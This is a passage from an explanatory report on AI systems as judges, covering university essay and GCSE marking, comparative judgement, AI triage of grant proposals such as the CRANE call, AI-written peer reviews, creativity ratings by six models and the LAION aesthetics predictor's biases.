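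Length and information density were associated with both human and AI marks. Essays with long, nested sentences tended to get slightly higher marks from AI, but sentence complexity had no detectable relation to human marks. This doesn't prove that the models reward complexity itself, because complex sentences may occur alongside other features that raise AI marks. The models' combined marks correlated more strongly than human marks did with 29 of the 33 surface features of the writing at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

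Nobody has shown that ornate nonsense like BABEL's could get a First from these models, and because they bunch their marks, any First would be hard to get. The more realistic worry is that a certain kind of polish could gradually become a less reliable sign of good work. If students learn that it earns a few extra marks, they will write that way, and the easiest way to do so is to have a language model write or edit the essay.

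### An exam where the AI did better than an examiner

The best evidence for AI marking comes from school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) covers 32,534 student answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The language models received the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

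In English, the two examiners agreed with each other at 0.65 on weighted kappa, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.75. The researchers compared the model with each examiner separately, not with their combined mark, so the comparison is fair. An AI judge can agree with two people more than they agree with each other if it shares their standard and applies it more consistently. If we treat kappa as a correlation and assume that the examiners' errors are independent, 0.75 implies that the model's marks correlate at about 0.93 with whatever the two examiners have in common.

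That result rests on 899 English answers to eight questions. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, and the data came from the company's own mock exams. They reported how harsh each model was on average, but not how it graded the best and worst essays. Still, the lead of 0.10 is hard to dismiss, since its confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.14 and the examiners and models had the same task.

The type of task may explain much of the contrast with universities. A GCSE mark scheme sets out in some detail what earns marks. One creative writing question, for example, had 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. Fox and colleagues also sampled answers across the full range of attainment, which makes them easier to rank. Most university essays score within a band of about 20 marks, and the difference between them may depend on whether an argument is original.

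In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) at Durham University compared AI grading across several kinds of physics work. On structured exam questions, five models ranked the answers much as human markers did, with correlations above 0.6 even when the models weren't given the solutions. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions to another set of questions, the models still ranked the answers reasonably well but marked correct ones down for not matching, which suggests they were partly checking answers against the supplied text.

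Five experienced markers each read 60 Durham scripts of five short essays, some of them written by AI. The markers hardly agreed on which scripts were better, with an average correlation of 0.054 between two markers' rankings. Without example essays, the models averaged about 14 marks lower than the people. When the researchers gave the models five of the scripts as examples, with their marks, the models came within about two marks of the human average, and the error of their combined mark on the other 55 scripts fell to 3.2. But the models still couldn't rank the scripts as the people did.

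An average error of 3.2 marks is nearly meaningless, even though two human markers differed by 6.8 on average. The human markers agreed so little that the averages of their five marks must have fallen close together. By a rough calculation, someone who gave every script 66 without reading it would have missed those averages by only two or three marks. No AI judge could have proved itself against this benchmark, and universities should not accept one on the strength of a low average error.

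### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, judges see different pairs of essays and pick the better one in each pair, instead of giving marks out of 100. A statistical model then places all the essays on a scale so that the judges' choices are as likely as possible. In the usual version, essay A beats essay B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's position minus B's. Essays at the same position each win half the time, an essay one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and an essay two units ahead wins 88%.

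The method handles human inconsistency well. A harsh judge and a lenient one can make the same choices, so differences in severity don't affect the outcome, and each result combines several people's views.

No More Marking, a British company that sells comparative judgement to schools, added AI judges in 2025. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reviews the first year. It distinguishes reliability, which is whether the same work would get the same result again, from validity, which is whether the result means what people take it to mean. A ten-word spelling test is very reliable but a poor measure of how well a child writes, and an AI that simply measured length would be almost perfectly reliable.

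On reliability, AI judges reportedly agree with one another more than human judges do. On validity, two people choose the same piece of creative writing from a pair about 85% of the time, and an AI judge and a person do so 82 to 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Suppose each pair has a winner that people prefer on balance, and judges make mistakes independently, with all people equally prone to them. Then 85% agreement means that each person picks the winner about 92% of the time and the AI judge about 89% of the time, which is a small gap.

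If AI judges tend to misjudge the same pairs of essays, adding more judges will raise the measured reliability without bringing the results closer to what people value.

Christodoulou and Wheadon offer two further checks. Pupils' results from one session to the next were similarly correlated in schools that used AI judges and schools that used human ones. In Australian schools, AI judges also produced the growth curve expected from earlier research, with rapid early improvement that later slows. The growth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because older children write more, and a program that counted words would probably produce a similar curve.

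Christodoulou also reads the cases where AI and human judges disagree most, and finds that most come from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She has looked for a systematic way to game the AI judges and found none. Her findings carry some weight because she is an experienced assessor who once argued against AI marking and still wants people among the judges, but they remain a company's account of its own product. Teachers had also used the system for only a year, and the pair warn that a test can lose validity gradually as schools teach to it. If AI judges favoured long-winded writing, teachers would eventually teach children to write that way.

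### Is a uniform marker a fairer one?

Human marking is slow, and tired people do much of it. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a lecturer who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each has to read and write 85,000 words for one assignment. Fox and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 GCSE papers with AI at between $1 and $120.

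Human marking is also inconsistent, and this is the strongest argument for handing it over to AI. At Durham, a student's mark depended far more on who read the script than on how good it was. Two students who hand in equally good essays can get different degree classes because different lecturers marked them. If one AI judge marks both, they are at least held to the same standard, and a student can't lose out because a lecturer marked the pile late at night. When the same models re-marked 100 essays over five days in OPRAISE, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time and GPT-5.4 84% of the time.

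This consistency matters most when a student's result depends on only a few essays. Suppose a typical human marker is off by about 6 marks in a random direction. If a single essay decides whether a student passes, an error that size could fail someone who should have passed, so a steadier marker would be a real gain. Over a degree with 20 essays and many different markers, most of these errors cancel out, and the average is off by only about 1.3 marks (6 / √20). But if one AI judge marks all 20 essays and undervalues First-class work by 8 marks every time, a student who consistently writes First-class essays will have an average 8 marks too low, and could get marks in the 60s throughout.

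AI marking is also less uniform than it appears, because the same model marks differently under different instructions. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across 27 prompts. Two universities that buy the same model could therefore apply different standards without having chosen to. Students and staff in OPRAISE's focus groups tolerated variation between human markers, and sometimes welcomed it, but were less willing to accept it from AI. Many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work.

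Schools can make grades depend less on who marks an essay without giving every essay to the same marker. Comparative judgement does this by pooling many people's choices between essays, though it takes more of their time. OPRAISE also suggests using AI as a second marker alongside a lecturer. Because AI marks bunch in the middle, the large gaps between the two marks that trigger a review would occur mostly on the strongest and weakest essays, which would then get a second human reader.

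## What happens when AI screens grant proposals and research papers?

Students who distrust an essay mark can often have the essay read again, but researchers whose funding bids fail at the first stage rarely get a second reading. If software rejected the bid, a human may never have read it, as happened to half the applicants in one British funding competition in 2026.

### The CRANE call

CRANE, a network that supports cybersecurity research in British universities, is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of the government's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In June 2026, CRANE invited its members to bid for grants of up to £50,000, from a total of about £580,000, for projects lasting up to nine months. Proposals could run to 4,000 words and would be judged on seven criteria, including research quality and novelty,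 the importance of the threat, deliverability and value for money (CRANE, 2026). Bids closed on 31 July and CRANE planned to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks for the whole assessment.

On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals in the call before any person saw them, which dismayed academics. Ten days later, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

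CRANE had told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment" of proposals, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The promise about ranking holds in a narrow sense, because a panel can still rank the proposals that the software leaves in. The promise about reviewers is much harder to reconcile with what happened, because a proposal that nobody read has no accountable reviewer. CRANE had also given the panel, not the software, the job of identifying applications that were not fundable. The call for proposals itself invited research on avoiding automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and on keeping meaningful human control when people work with AI.

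The call document does not name a model or explain how the tool scored proposals. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the reassessment. It is also unclear whether CRANE set a minimum standard that half the proposals failed to meet or decided in advance to drop the lower half. If it decided in advance, a strong field would lose strong proposals however well the tool ranked them.

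The reassessment could produce unusually good evidence about the tool's mistakes. These normally go unseen because no one reviews the proposals that triage rejects, but people will now review the ones CRANE's tool rejected. If the new reviewers don't know which ones those were, the number that win funding will give a fair idea of how many proposals worth funding the triage would have excluded.

### More bids for the same number of grants

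UKRI assessed 15,436 applications in 2017–18 and 30,550 in 2024–25, but made only 3% more awards (UKRI, 2025). The share that won funding fell from 36% to 19%, though UKRI has since revised the 19% to 21%.

AI probably explains part of the rise in grant applications. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Research on Research Institute (RoRI) figures reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Growth ranged from 14% to 142% by scheme, and RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* attributes a significant part of it to AI. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) points out that money has also become tighter, which puts researchers and universities under more pressure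 to win the remaining grants.

UKRI's newest figures support Salmon. It made only 3,567 awards in 2025–26, partly because some funding opportunities were paused, and it reports an award rate of 19%. If UKRI calculated that rate as it did before, it assessed roughly 19,000 applications, far fewer than the year before. The low award rate would then be due mainly to a shortage of grants, which no triage tool can fix.

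UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) aims to halve its processing times for grant bids by 2031, with a 90-day target for researcher-initiated bids, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September 2026, it announced eight measures to start in October. Some should reduce the number of bids, such as agreeing limits with universities or making larger and longer awards. UKRI will also use more distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, and test an initial screening in which its own staff could reject bids without sending them to reviewers.

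UKRI's plans for AI are much more cautious than what CRANE did with UKRI's money. The UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how to fund research, will compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions that people made. UKRI says that human judgment will stay central. (The European Research Council goes further and bans its reviewers from delegating their assessments to AI.)

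A trial on old applications is a sensible start because nobody loses a grant if the AI does badly. But it only tests whether the AI reproduces past panels' decisions, not whether those decisions were right. Past applicants also wrote for human readers. Once researchers know that a model reads first, they will probably test drafts on similar models, so a tool that did well on old applications may do worse on new ones.

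Some alternatives to AI triage also leave proposals without a careful human reading. When a funder caps the number of bids from each university, the university has to choose which ones to send. According to a UKRI-commissioned review cited by Salmon, universities may have less experience of selection and make worse choices. A recent UKRI scheme accepted only one lead application from each organisation. A researcher who loses the internal contest may get no expert reader and may not appear in the funder's statistics.

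### How well can a model rank proposals?

UKRI has opened past proposals to researchers who want to test AI reviewers (Chemistry World, *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*). The largest published test so far, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), used 2,267 proposals from four 2023 funding calls, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council. Academic reviewers had scored each proposal from 1 to 6. Funding panel members, who had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, had also scored the shortlisted proposals from 0 to 10.

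Because the proposals were confidential, Thelwall and colleagues worked inside a secure UKRI system with no internet access and could use only models small enough to run there. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, along with DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The models received the funder's assessment criteria but only the vision and approach sections of each proposal, not those on the team, budget, data management or ethics. The researchers gave the Gemma models each proposal ten times, with slightly different wording, and averaged the scores.

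Like the essay markers, the models bunched their scores together. Reviewers' scores typically varied by about 0.8 points around their average, while scores from Gemma 3 27B, the best model, varied by about 0.3. All the models also scored more generously than the reviewers. Neither difference matters if a funder only wants a ranking, so Thelwall and colleagues measured how well the models' rankings matched people's. The table shows average rank correlations for Gemma 3 27B.

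| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma agreed with a reviewer almost as well as a second reviewer did, but the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Thelwall and colleagues suggest some reasons for this. In a field with competing schools of thought, a score may depend on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's own beliefs, and reviewers also tend to be harsher on subjects they know well.

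The gap with panel members is much larger, partly because of the study's design. Panel members saw the whole proposal and had all read the same reviews before scoring, which would bring their scores closer together, while Gemma saw only two sections and no reviews. But panel members scored only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to tell apart, and still agreed at 0.38. Gemma's scores captured little of whatever panel members added by comparing many proposals and weighing the reviews.

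Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the models are too weak to replace experts at the panel stage. They think the models' scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, stand in for one human reviewer, or check for bias.

Gemma's ranking correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. We can use this to estimate how many good proposals a funder would lose by screening with it, treating the reviewers' top fifth as the ones worth funding because UKRI funds about that share. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a funder that rejected half of all proposals, as CRANE's tool did, would lose about 35% of that top fifth, compared with 50% if it rejected proposals at random. Rejecting only the lowest-ranked tenth would lose about 4% of the top fifth, compared with 10% at random.

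A single human reviewer would also be a poor filter. Reviewers agree so little that one person rejecting half the proposals alone would reject roughly 30% of those that the other reviewers put in their top fifth. So if CRANE's tool was about as good as Gemma, much of the problem was letting any single reader reject so many proposals. Funders normally use several reviewers and then a panel because each reader is so unreliable.

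### A smaller cut, with people checking

The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona has used a more careful version of triage. Three algorithms trained on successful past applications look for biomedical proposals with little chance of winning. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a funding round in which they flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two people checked those 122 and put 46 back. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 proposals to specialist reviewers, and 34 of those won funding.

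The foundation's Bouzón-Arnáiz justified the method by saying that the rejected proposals had "no chance of being finally selected", but the published figures can't establish that. About 5% of the proposals sent to reviewers won funding, so about four of the 76 rejected proposals would have won if they had been as good as the rest. To find out whether the real number is closer to four or zero, the foundation would have to send some flagged proposals to reviewers without telling them which ones were flagged.

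Still, the design limits the damage. The process rejected about a tenth of the proposals rather than half, and people overruled the algorithms on more than a third of the proposals the algorithms flagged. The algorithms may often have been wrong, or the checkers may have been cautious. Either way, 46 research teams got a full review that they would not have had if the software had decided alone.

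### Would a better model do better?

Thelwall and colleagues describe their results as conservative because Gemma 3 27B is a small model by the standards of 2026 and worked with incomplete proposals. Larger models might well rank grant proposals better, and the smallest Gemma did much worse than the largest. But the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did consistently worse than Gemma 3 27B. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a study at a single physics facility in which an unnamed model's scores aligned strongly with those of experts. Perhaps proposals for one facility are similar enough to be easier to compare.

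*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested much stronger models on 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance (50%) and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than guessing, and the decline in November may be noise. The gap between the models and people is too wide to dismiss as chance. The proposals concerned one young field, where even experts disagree about what will work, so the results may not carry over to fields like materials science. But the newer models are better than their predecessors at almost everything else,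 and they showed no improvement on this task. A funder can't assume that the next model will choose better proposals because it is better at mathematics or programming.

One reason may be that a proposal describes work nobody has done yet. A model can check a proof or run a program and learn from the result, but the only quick feedback on a proposal is expert opinion. Even the eventual outcome is an imperfect guide to its quality, as Thelwall and colleagues note, because a reasonable idea for a vaccine can fail through side effects nobody could have predicted.

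### Do the models share a view of good research?

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), gave several open models 142 Swedish medical research fellowship applications from 1994. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.34 on average and with the human reviewers' scores at 0.22. Human panels agreed with each other about twice as strongly as the models agreed with the panels, though a panel's combined score is steadier than one person's.

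The health answers in Indian languages showed the same pattern. If five foundations each bought a different model, the models' first cuts would probably be more like each other than like the judgment of the reviewers they replaced, so an applicant would gain less by trying another foundation. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because the evidence comes from small models and 142 proposals.

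Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold obtained these Swedish records in the 1990s and showed that the reviewers had favoured men, and applicants with ties to a committee member, over others with similar publication records. A model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have copied their bias. Some disagreement could therefore be an improvement, but we can't tell from the correlations alone which disagreements are improvements and which are mistakes.

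Gemma 3 27B agreed more closely with the reviewers when it saw only a proposal's title and summary (0.33) than when it saw the whole text (0.24). The sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Messy text may also explain it, since the applications were scans of old printed documents, partly in translation. But if the difference held up on modern proposals, it would suggest that the models respond mainly to how an idea sounds in outline and gain little from the detail of the method, which is where many proposals fail.

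### Reviews of papers

Journals and conferences are short of reviewers too, and some reviewers have quietly let AI write their reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied a conference where AI had generated 21% of the peer reviews. Those reviews scored papers one point higher on average than human reviews did, and gave less weight to clarity and significance. Part of the difference may come from the reviewers themselves, since those who let AI write their reviews might already be more lenient or less interested.

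The extra point would do little harm if every review had it, because the papers' ranking would not change. But AI writes only a fifth of the reviews, so a paper's chances depend partly on how many AI reviews it happens to get. If each paper has four reviews and the AI-generated ones fall at random, about 39% of papers would have none and about 20% would have two or more. Having two or more would raise a paper's average score by at least half a point, which could easily decide whether it gets into a competitive conference. Delegation by individual reviewers can therefore make verdicts less consistent at first, even if the AI reviews resemble one another.

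The shift in weights would matter more as AI reviewing spread. If AI generated every review, the extra point would largely stop favoring some papers over others, but clarity and significance would count for less. Authors would have less reason to explain their work well or to choose an important question over an easy one.

AI can still help reviewers without replacing their judgment. Thelwall and colleagues cite research in which models gave helpful suggestions to conference reviewers, and other work in which models' quality scores for papers correlated positively with experts' scores. In a small test on six grant proposals, a model's comments were not good enough to replace human ones but contained some useful points. Reviewers keep their own standard when they read the paper and then ask a model what they missed, rather than submitting the model's review.

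### Does AI reward research that is already under way?

Judgments of significance also matter most for neglected subjects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe two hypothetical researchers. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, agreed measure of success or partner in the news industry, so the researcher might spend the first year establishing these. The other proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. If panels keep making that choice, the lack of past research on the first language will keep it poorly studied.

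Trattner and LaRosa, both at the University of Bergen, argue that AI is likely to strengthen this habit. When anyone can produce a polished application, panels learn less from good writing, so they may rely more on preliminary data, established partnerships and a record of delivering past projects. These help predict whether a project will succeed, but researchers need money and time to acquire them. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon have proposed going further, with funders putting more weight on investigators, their teams and their research programmes, and with safeguards such as money reserved for those who would otherwise lose out.

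The best evidence that early success leads to more success predates AI. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, who compared young researchers with nearly identical review scores just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply again, and Bol and colleagues found no sign that better research by the winners explained it. So a marginal rejection can reduce a researcher's funding for years, and this would presumably also be true of a rejection by an AI tool that ranks proposals only a little better than chance.

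Nobody seems to have measured whether AI makes panels rely more on track records. The prediction is plausible, because panels that can no longer trust the prose have to look at something else. But panels could also use evidence that doesn't depend on past funding. UKRI, for instance, plans to use interviews for some higher-risk awards, and an interview can show whether an applicant understands the project.

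AI judges might also favour readiness directly. A system like la Caixa's will tend to reproduce the preferences of earlier panels, including any preference for subjects that already had data and partners. A general-purpose model might do the same if its criteria include whether the plan is realistic, as CRANE's did, since a project that already has data will usually look more realistic. Human reviewers share this preference, but they disagree so much that an unusual proposal sometimes reaches a reviewer who cares about the subject. A single model that scores such proposals low would reject them every time.

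An AI judge could also help here, because a funder can withhold names, institutions and past grants from a model much more easily than from panel members who know the field. Thelwall and colleagues' models did not receive the section on the team, so they had less opportunity to reward a famous name. That would not have helped the small-language project much, though, because the description of its method would still reveal the missing dataset.

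Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, awarded according to how much uncertainty the work would resolve. The small-language researcher could spend a year building the dataset and then compete with the English-language project on more equal terms. This would help whether people or AI judge the proposals. Researchers could also use UKRI's trial on past applications to check whether AI puts such projects at a greater disadvantage, by picking out the proposals with little preliminary data and seeing whether the AI ranked them lower than the panels did.

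## What happens when AI ranks creative work?

Researchers can test an AI judge of creative work only against people's opinions, because a story or painting, unlike a funded project, has no later outcome to check.

Most of the research covers language models that rate written ideas and image models that score how good a picture looks. The image-scoring models have had more influence so far, because developers used one to choose training images for early image generators.

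### What six models count as creative

People judge creativity by more than novelty. A questionnaire from earlier research lists 26 standards they use, including rarity, ease of use, artistry, brand name and fashionability. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, gave the questionnaire to GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5-8K, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models rated from 1 to 7 how important each standard was to a product being creative, and answered every question 100 times.

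On average, the six models rated 17 of the 26 standards above the scale's midpoint of 4. The power to shift a paradigm scored highest (6.77) and brand name lowest (1.70). The models gave little weight to an idea's social, market and reputational context, and only one of the five standards of this kind, credibility, scored above 4. Feasibility scored 3.35, which suggests that being unworkable would count little against a brilliant idea.

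The figure of 17 is generous, because Lyu and colleagues set out to count a standard only if its whole confidence interval lay above the midpoint, and only 11 averages pass that test. Surprise and functionality, for example, average above 4, but the models disagree about them too much for their intervals to pass. The comparison with people is also indirect, since the claim that people use all 26 standards comes from the earlier research.

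A separate experiment tested whether the models ignore context. The researchers wrote plain descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, then made versions with one extra sentence on a topic such as the product's brand or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised creativity ratings by an average of 0.18 points among 1,195 people, who each rated one product, and by 0.01 among the six models. People responded most to fashionability (0.33) and brand (0.29). For social approval and credibility, the researchers found no clear difference between people and models.

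A prestigious brand doesn't make a gadget more inventive, so ignoring marketing context isn't necessarily a failing in the models. Competitions that hide entrants' names want the same indifference from their human judges, and Lyu and colleagues suggest using the models' indifference in the early screening of research proposals. But some originality depends on context outside the object. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a urinal, and a judge who ignored the history of art would have no reason to admire it. The experiment tested marketing context, so it can't show how models would judge such a work.

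### How far the models differ

The same study contains good evidence that AI judges do not all share one standard. When the researchers sorted the questionnaire answers by similarity, each of the six models' answers formed a separate group. Some models also accepted far more standards than others, and those models tended to rate ideas more as people did. The comparison with people used 1,103 ideas that 293 people wrote about two workplace problems and about saving water. Three trained raters and all six models scored the ideas.

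| Model | Standards it rated as important | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5-8K | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |

All six models treated novelty as central and brand as peripheral, but they differed on many of the criteria in between. GPT-4.1 mini gave artistry 6.27 and credibility 5.56, while Gemini gave them 4.00 and 3.00. Lyu and colleagues conclude that organisations shouldn't treat the models as interchangeable, because the choice of model affects which ideas win.

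The sorting shows that the models differ consistently, but the differences may be small. Each model gave almost the same answers all 100 times, so even a slight difference would put it in its own group. The average ratings that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini gave the 26 standards correlate at 0.88, although the two are at opposite ends of the table. GPT-4.1 mini also rated everything about a point higher on average, which puts more standards above a fixed midpoint and accounts for part of its apparent breadth.

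The six models' ratings of the ideas seem to agree with one another much more than with people's ratings. Averaging judges helps a lot when they disagree for unrelated reasons, but averaging these six raised the correlation with people only from about 0.46, the typical figure for one model, to 0.50. If the models spread their scores about equally, such a small gain implies that their ratings correlated with one another at roughly 0.8. The three trained people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.45, and a similar calculation suggests that a typical model's ratings would correlate with one of those people's at about 0.36.

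Suppose a competition shortlists the best tenth of its entries and scores follow a bell curve. Two AI models whose scores correlate at 0.8 would have about 56% of their shortlists in common, so swapping one for the other would change nearly half the shortlist. Two people whose scores correlate at 0.45 would share only about 30%, so swapping them would change about 70% of it. Part of this difference arises because each model's score was an average of five attempts, which smooths out its inconsistencies, while each person scored an idea once.

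So the models have their own standards, but these standards vary less than people's do. The six models were small and cheap, and the entries were short practical ideas, so the figures may not apply to stronger models or to novels and songs.

### The score that chose the pictures

The best-documented case of an AI judge shaping creative tools is the LAION aesthetics predictor. LAION is a German non-profit that publishes open training data for AI, including a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. That was too many for people to sort by hand, so LAION's founder, a high-school teacher named Christoph Schuhmann, trained a model to pick out the good-looking images by predicting how people would rate them.

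*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings to three sources through code, blog posts and an unlisted video.

| Training set | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of a photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
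| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

To score a picture, the predictor first runs it through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image into a list of numbers summarising its content. The predictor then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to estimate how much people would like the picture on a scale of 1 to 10. Its standard of judgment is therefore a list of features and weights, and the weights were set during training to bring the estimates close to the ratings.

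Schuhmann also relied on his own judgment. More complicated versions of the predictor made slightly smaller errors, but he preferred the pictures that the simple one ranked highest (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). He decided how to combine the three sets of ratings by eye too.

LAION then scored 2.37 billion pictures with English captions and published the ones that scored above certain cut-offs. A cut-off of 5 kept 600 million pictures, about a quarter of the total. A cut-off of 6 kept 12 million, and 6.5 kept only 625,000. The team behind Stable Diffusion, one of the first image generators that anyone could download, trained its first version on the pictures scoring 5 or more. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down* that the image generator Midjourney used the same set for its later training. A generator learns to make pictures like the ones it trains on, so pictures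 scoring below 5 could not influence these tools at that stage.

Other developers used the predictor too. *Wan* (2025), which presents a video generator, calls it "widely adopted" and describes using it for a first pass over the training images, before scoring the data again with the developers' own model. *Raccoon* (2025) and *PAN* (2025) describe filtering training videos with LAION's scorer or its founder's. The filter in *Kairos* (2026), a system for robots and other physical AI, has the same basic design. But *ContentV* (2025) found that a scorer trained on LAION data strongly preferred high colour contrast, and introduced a replacement for video.

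It is hard to tell how much the predictor still matters to commercial image generators, because companies now disclose little about their training data. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, described the data for its 2024 model only in vague terms.

### Whose taste was it?

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the scores for the AI-generated pictures, and according to the project's own documentation, their taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Far more people rated the photographs, but they too came from a narrow group. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 busiest reviewers, and of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

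Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold researchers often use for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by Hokusai or Hiroshige. No work from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman departments reached 6.5.

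The researchers also scored 81,444 mostly modern Western works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's did. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the top-scoring works. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more.

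Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an "imperial gaze", a "realist gaze" and a "male gaze". The evidence for a realist bias is very strong. The evidence for a Western bias is harder to interpret, because most of the museum's images are photographs of objects such as pots, coins and armour, and the predictor scores nearly all of those low. The median for European sculpture and decorative arts was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Islamic art reached 6 more often than European sculpture did. The researchers acknowledge that a bias toward flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap, but that bias would still disadvantage any culture whose greatest art is carving or metalwork.

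The claim about the male gaze is based on captions. In LAION's own collection, pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than average to score 6.5 or higher, and pictures whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Web captions are a rough guide to what a picture shows, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The results depend heavily on the cut-off. The audit concentrates on 6.5, but the first Stable Diffusion used 5, and more than half of the works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí would pass at that level. The filter therefore rejected less modern art than the audit's main figures suggest. It would still have rejected just over half of the abstract paintings, and more than half of the images in 15 of the museum's 19 departments.

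This audit shows that the standard used to sort billions of images came from a few hundred volunteers, one photography site and one teacher's judgment. Caldas Vianna's *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* made an early version of this complaint and proposed collecting ratings from people in the Global South and people who rarely use computers. The audit doesn't show how much the predictor changed the generated pictures, because it didn't compare the same generator trained with and without the filter.

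### The judges that came next

Many developers now also train image generators with a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pictures and then scores the generator's images. The preference model has a more direct influence than a filter because the generator learns to produce images that score well.

Some of these judges strongly favor conventionally attractive pictures. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preference model HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures can score 10 to 15. In one test of deliberately unattractive images, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a conventional one that did not. The model would be a poor guide for a filmmaker who had a good reason to want an ugly image.

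The way developers collect ratings may explain this. According to Guo and colleagues, the people who rated pictures for HPSv3 first had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time, and the developers then kept only the pairs on which raters agreed almost completely. That makes the data cleaner but removes the pictures that divide people. The researchers who first compiled the photography ratings behind LAION's predictor noticed that photographs with widely split votes were often unconventional. LAION trained on the average score, which can be the same for a picture that everyone finds acceptable and one that half the voters love and half hate.

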